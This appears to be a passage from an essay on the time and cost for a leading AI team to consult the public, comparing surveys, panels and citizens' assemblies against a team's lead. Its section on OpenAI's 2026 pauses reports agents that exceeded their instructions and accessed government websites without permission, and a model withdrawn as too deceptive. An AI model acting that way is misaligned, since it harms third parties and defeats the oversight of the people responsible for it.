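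## What consulting ordinary people would cost a leading team

In the earlier examples, a public consultation takes half a month. Real ones have taken from a few days to a year and a half, and the quick ones leave people little time to think.

### From question to answer

An online survey is the fastest method. Polling firms can question a thousand people in two or three days, so a team that spent a few days writing fair questions could have its answer in about a week. Very large surveys take longer. For Anthropic (2026), the polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans about AI from November 1 to December 11, 2025. Anthropic published the results six months later, but a company in a hurry could have used them much sooner.

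A deliberative poll gives a representative sample of people time to read balanced briefing materials, question experts and talk in small groups before they answer. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes one held in November 2025 with six companies, including Meta and Microsoft. The 503 participants, from the United States and India, used an AI-assisted online platform to discuss how AI agents should behave. The results reached the press about three months later, in mid-February, in *Stanford Leads Unprecedented Cross-Industry Forum to Shape the Future of AI Agents* (2026).

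The members of a citizens' assembly go further and write recommendations together. Organizers choose them by lottery, and they meet several times. According to the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, about half of the assemblies and similar processes it has figures on needed at least 12 weeks of preparation, and almost all needed at least five. Participants then met for an average of 3.7 full days, spread over 6.6 weeks. An average process with 12 weeks of preparation therefore takes a little over four months. National assemblies can take much longer. The 150 members of the French Citizens' Convention on Climate, an example the OECD gives, met from October 2019 to June 2020, and the convention cost more than €5 million.

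A standing panel avoids most of the preparation because its members are already chosen. *Catching the deliberative wave* describes one in East Belgium, a permanent body of 24 randomly selected citizens. The OECD counted 41 permanent arrangements for public deliberation in 2023, up from 22 in 2020. Most are local or regional, and none was built to answer an AI company quickly. But citizens' juries, the most common one-off panels, meet for only about four days, so a standing panel could probably answer a question within two weeks.

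| Method | Time to an answer | People | Likely cost | What the team learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid survey | 1 week | 1,000 or more | Tens of thousands of dollars or less | First reactions |
| Standing panel | 2 weeks | A few dozen | Hundreds of thousands of dollars a year | A small group's considered view |
| Deliberative poll | 3 months | About 500 | Hundreds of thousands of dollars | Informed individual opinions |
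| Citizens' assembly | 4 months or more | Up to about 150 | Up to several million dollars | Joint recommendations, with reasons |

Apart from the French figure, the costs are rough guesses, but money is unlikely to be the obstacle. Running a single emulation costs an estimated $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, so the price of the French convention would cover about three days to two weeks.

### How many consultations fit into a lead

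The budget formula gives the number of consultations a leading team has time for. Suppose the team keeps one month of its lead in reserve and stops all work while it waits.

| Method | Months of waiting | 3-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid survey | 0.25 | 8 | 44 |
| Standing panel | 0.5 | 4 | 22 |
| Assembly prepared in advance | 1.5 | 1 | 7 |
| Deliberative poll | 3 | 0 | 3 |
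| Assembly from scratch | 4.3 | 0 | 2 |

A team can prepare an assembly in advance if it anticipates the question. The team keeps working while the organizers choose members and write the briefing materials, and stops only when the meetings begin.

Pausing only part of the work also helps. If all work has to wait, a team with a three-month lead can't run a deliberative poll or set up an assembly from scratch without losing its lead. If only 40 percent has to wait, it can do one or the other. The assembly would take more than four months to give its answer, but the team would lose only about 1.7 months of progress and would still be ahead.

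With no rival at all, the formula sets no limit, and the team could use whichever method suited the question. But frequent consultation would slow it down a lot. A team thinking at 50 times human speed does about a year of thinking every week. If it faced one major decision per year of thinking and waited half a month for the public's answer each time, it would work less than a third of the time. It would still do about 16 years of thinking per calendar year, which seems fast enough for most purposes.

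### Asking in advance, or only about what can't be undone

A team could ask the public for general principles before it needs them. If the team kept working in the meantime, the consultation would not reduce its lead.

AI companies have tried small versions of this. In 2023, Anthropic invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for an AI system and vote on one another's suggestions. The resulting rules overlapped by about 50 percent with the ones Anthropic had written for its model, Claude. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's rules but continued to use its own for Claude.

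OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar exercise with about 1,000 people in 19 countries. They ranked possible replies to difficult prompts, and OpenAI compared their rankings with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The rankings matched the Model Spec about 80 percent of the time. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest. It also said it was less likely to adopt changes to the Model Spec's highest-ranking rules, so the public had the least influence over the most important rules.

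Somebody also has to interpret the principles. OpenAI used one of its own models to work out which replies the Model Spec favored, and warned that another model might interpret the same text differently. An accelerated team would run into situations nobody had foreseen, and would decide for itself what the public's principles meant in them. Principles agreed in advance work well for predictable questions, but they can't replace consulting the public about new ones.

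A team could also save its consultations for decisions it can't reverse. Suppose it makes 20 major decisions in a year and only two are irreversible. With a 12-month lead, it could put both to a full assembly, prepared from scratch, and have more than two months left over. With a three-month lead, it could hold one prepared assembly and have half a month left, enough to ask a standing panel or run two quick surveys.

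However, the team would be tempted to call an awkward decision reversible. The American government chose which nuclear questions to open to the public, and it mostly excluded the hydrogen bomb. *Eight ways to institutionalise deliberative democracy* describes two arrangements that would make it harder to keep such questions from the public. A permanent assembly can have the power to choose the question and call a new panel to answer it, or a rule can require public deliberation before certain kinds of decisions.

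People might also tell the team to stop consulting them. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports on a series of international surveys in which 58 percent of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. A team that took this as permission to decide everything would never consult the public again, which is a good reason to put a time limit on any such permission.

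### What faster methods lose

Quick answers can leave out the conditions that people care about. Participants in the Stanford forum were cautious about using AI agents for high-stakes medical or financial tasks. During their discussions, they became more open to such uses if the agents had safeguards, such as asking for approval before completing an action. A survey that only asked whether people wanted medical agents would have recorded their caution but not the safeguards that might overcome it. A survey could also ask about safeguards, but researchers would have to think of the right ones first.

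AI interviewers can get longer answers quickly. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in one week of December 2025 and adapted its follow-up questions to their answers. But a team that interviewed only its customers would probably underestimate how worried everyone else was. In Anthropic's survey of the American public, 54 percent of people who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70 percent of people who didn't use AI at all.

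Consulting AI systems that represent people would be faster still. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a public website. An AI agent interviews each user, remembers what it learns, and can then join discussions while the user is away. Users can correct their agent's contributions later.

The agents' opinions were more alike than they should have been. Opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.649 when agents first interviewed their users about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Opinions were no less alike when agents knew more about their users.

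The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. But Low and colleagues suspect that the underlying model's own views influenced the results, which would be a serious problem for an AI research team. If the delegates ran on the same model as the team, the team might get back its own views instead of those of the people it meant to consult.

### Whether anyone had to obey

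None of the companies had to do what the public told them. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) calls the Stanford results "considered feedback" and contains no promise to follow them. By the definition used here, the forum was a consultation only if the companies were waiting for the answers before making a decision, and there is no sign that they were.

Governments have sometimes gone further. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 randomly chosen citizens spent five weekends discussing abortion, starting in November 2016, and recommended changing the constitution. The government didn't have to accept the recommendation, but it held a binding referendum in May 2018, and about two thirds of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban.

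The Irish process took 18 months, as long as the whole full-speed period in Gan's model. A team with a 12-month lead couldn't stop all its work for that long without losing the lead. If only 40 percent of the work had to wait, the team would lose about seven months of progress and still be ahead.

### OpenAI's pauses

No leading AI developer has yet stopped to wait for the public, but OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026 for safety reasons.

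On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that the company's upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. The new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." Monitoring alone added roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored work. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

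The company also accepted a rule that could cause more delays. Staff must pause the training run if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert about a model's behavior is a false alarm (Fortune, 2026).

The next pause came in September, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without permission. This time OpenAI set no end date, saying it would resume training its most advanced models "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). The pause lasted from September 20 to October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

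During that pause, OpenAI canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and too willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

Together, the two pauses lasted about 25 days, long enough for a standing panel to answer one question and get well into another. OpenAI paused even though Anthropic, a close rival, wasn't stopping. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the August announcement came days after Anthropic had insisted that it didn't need to slow down. Anthropic was much closer to OpenAI than the rival in *AI 2027* is to OpenBrain, whose leaders decide against a pause because that rival is two months behind.

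The delays don't seem to have set OpenAI back much. About a week after Anthropic set a record in November, OpenAI's next model roughly tied it. Perhaps the canceled model would have kept OpenAI ahead for that week. Nobody can say how far ahead the company would have been without the pauses, but it clearly remained competitive despite them.

This is good evidence that a leading developer can absorb a few weeks of delay, but much weaker evidence that one would delay its work to consult the public, because OpenAI benefited from stopping. A model that deceives its users or breaks into other people's computers is bad for business, so fixing it protects the company as well as the public. A public consultation might lead only to an instruction to do something less profitable. OpenAI also continued much of its other work, and it moved safety research to the new secure systems first.

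OpenAI also kept control of the decision. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. The leaders could restart work whenever they were satisfied, whereas a real consultation would make them wait for people they didn't employ.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praised the cancellation but found it worrying that a private company was making the decision at all. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic because of the delay, and competitors had a strong incentive to take advantage of it.

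### Affording it and wanting it

Those users show why removing the rivals might not help. Competition pushes a company to hurry, but it also gives other people some power over the company. Customers can switch to a rival, and employees can quit to work elsewhere, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. These customers wanted speed, but they could use the same power to demand a say.

As a team's lead grows, it can consult ordinary people more easily but feels less outside pressure to do so. Once it has no rivals, nobody can threaten to leave it for a competitor. A lead long enough for a citizens' assembly might also be long enough for the team to ignore the assembly's recommendations.

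The most serious objection to relying on a lead is that the leading team may not want to consult ordinary people, which the race argument doesn't address. Refuting that argument removes one excuse for not consulting, but it makes no difference to a team that never meant to consult.

### Reasons to hurry without a race

A team without rivals might still feel that it has no time to wait, sometimes with good reason, because earlier technology could save lives. About 60 million people die each year, or 2.5 million every half month. If the team's discoveries would prevent 1 percent of those deaths, and a half-month consultation delayed the discoveries by as long, about 25,000 more people would die. The public would presumably want to take those deaths into account. In Anthropic's survey, 48 percent of Americans put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, more than chose any other hope.

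A consultation could save more lives than were lost to the delay if it made a catastrophe less likely. With 8 billion people alive, it would only have to reduce the chance of a disaster that killed everyone by about one in 320,000. But a consultation on how to share the wealth from AI might not affect the risk of disaster, in which case the team would have to justify the delay on grounds of fairness.

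The team could often avoid the choice by continuing its medical research while waiting for an answer about something else. Even a complete stop might not delay a cure, because leads like the ones from the mouse-brain data still have to be tested in laboratories. If the laboratories already had months of leads to test, two weeks without new ones would make no difference.

Investors may be less willing than patients to wait. Axios reported that, at the time of the August pause, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and Jackson saw signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of safety problems. A company without competitors would still have investors waiting for returns. In Gan's model, such a company loses 0.25 percent of the value of its rewards for each month of delay. If those rewards were worth $1 trillion, a half-month wait would cost $1.25 billion,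 hundreds of times the price of even the French convention. A company might accept that once or twice for a very important decision, but it would be reluctant to accept it every month.

Some teams would be impatient, because half a month could be decades of thinking for a very fast team. Its members could switch themselves off until the answer came, but they would have to think the answer was worth waiting for. After decades of studying a question, they might feel sure that ordinary people had nothing to add.

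### Where the pressure might come from

The best reply to the objection is that a team could have reasons other than competition to consult ordinary people, including simply wanting to. OpenAI introduced its exercise by saying, "No single person or institution should define how an ideal AI should behave." Anthropic wrote that the direction of AI "should not be set only by the companies building it," and it published the finding that only 15 percent of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about the technology.

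These statements may well be sincere, but the companies have acted on them only where doing so required little of them. They asked about the behavior of agents and the wording of replies, and they didn't hold back a model until the public had answered. In the same survey, Anthropic didn't ask Americans whether it should train its next model, but 27 percent put slowing AI development for safety among the three steps they most wanted, and 44 percent chose putting safety before growth.

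A law could instead require a leading team to consult the public. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company assesses and reduces serious risks under a California law and the EU's AI Act, but those duties don't require it to consult the public. Such a requirement can bind even an organization with no competitors. The Irish government had no rival government at home, but it still couldn't lift the abortion ban without a referendum, because the constitution requires one for any amendment.

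The Irish government obeys that rule partly because courts, voters and its own officials would stop it if it didn't. They might not be able to stop a team with a decisive strategic advantage. A law on consultation would therefore have to take effect while the team still depended on the state, for example for chips or electricity, and the state would have to keep some way of enforcing it afterward.

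Employees are another source of pressure and have already had some success. In March 2026, OpenAI indefinitely postponed an erotic version of ChatGPT after staff and investors objected, according to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026). In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with its competitors. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) linked the change to resignations, public warnings from former researchers and news of security breaches. It's hard to separate the effects of the resignations and the breaches, and employees weren't asking for a public vote in either case.

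Employees have this influence because the company needs them, and it will need them less as AI takes over the research. By the time a team has a lead of several years, its human staff may be easy to replace. In a team of emulations, the members would still be doing the work and could refuse to continue. But their managers could go back to copies saved before the disagreement, or choose more obedient people to copy, as Shulman warned. Dissent is therefore likely to be most useful early, when employees can still insist on a law or company rule that will bind the team after they lose their influence.
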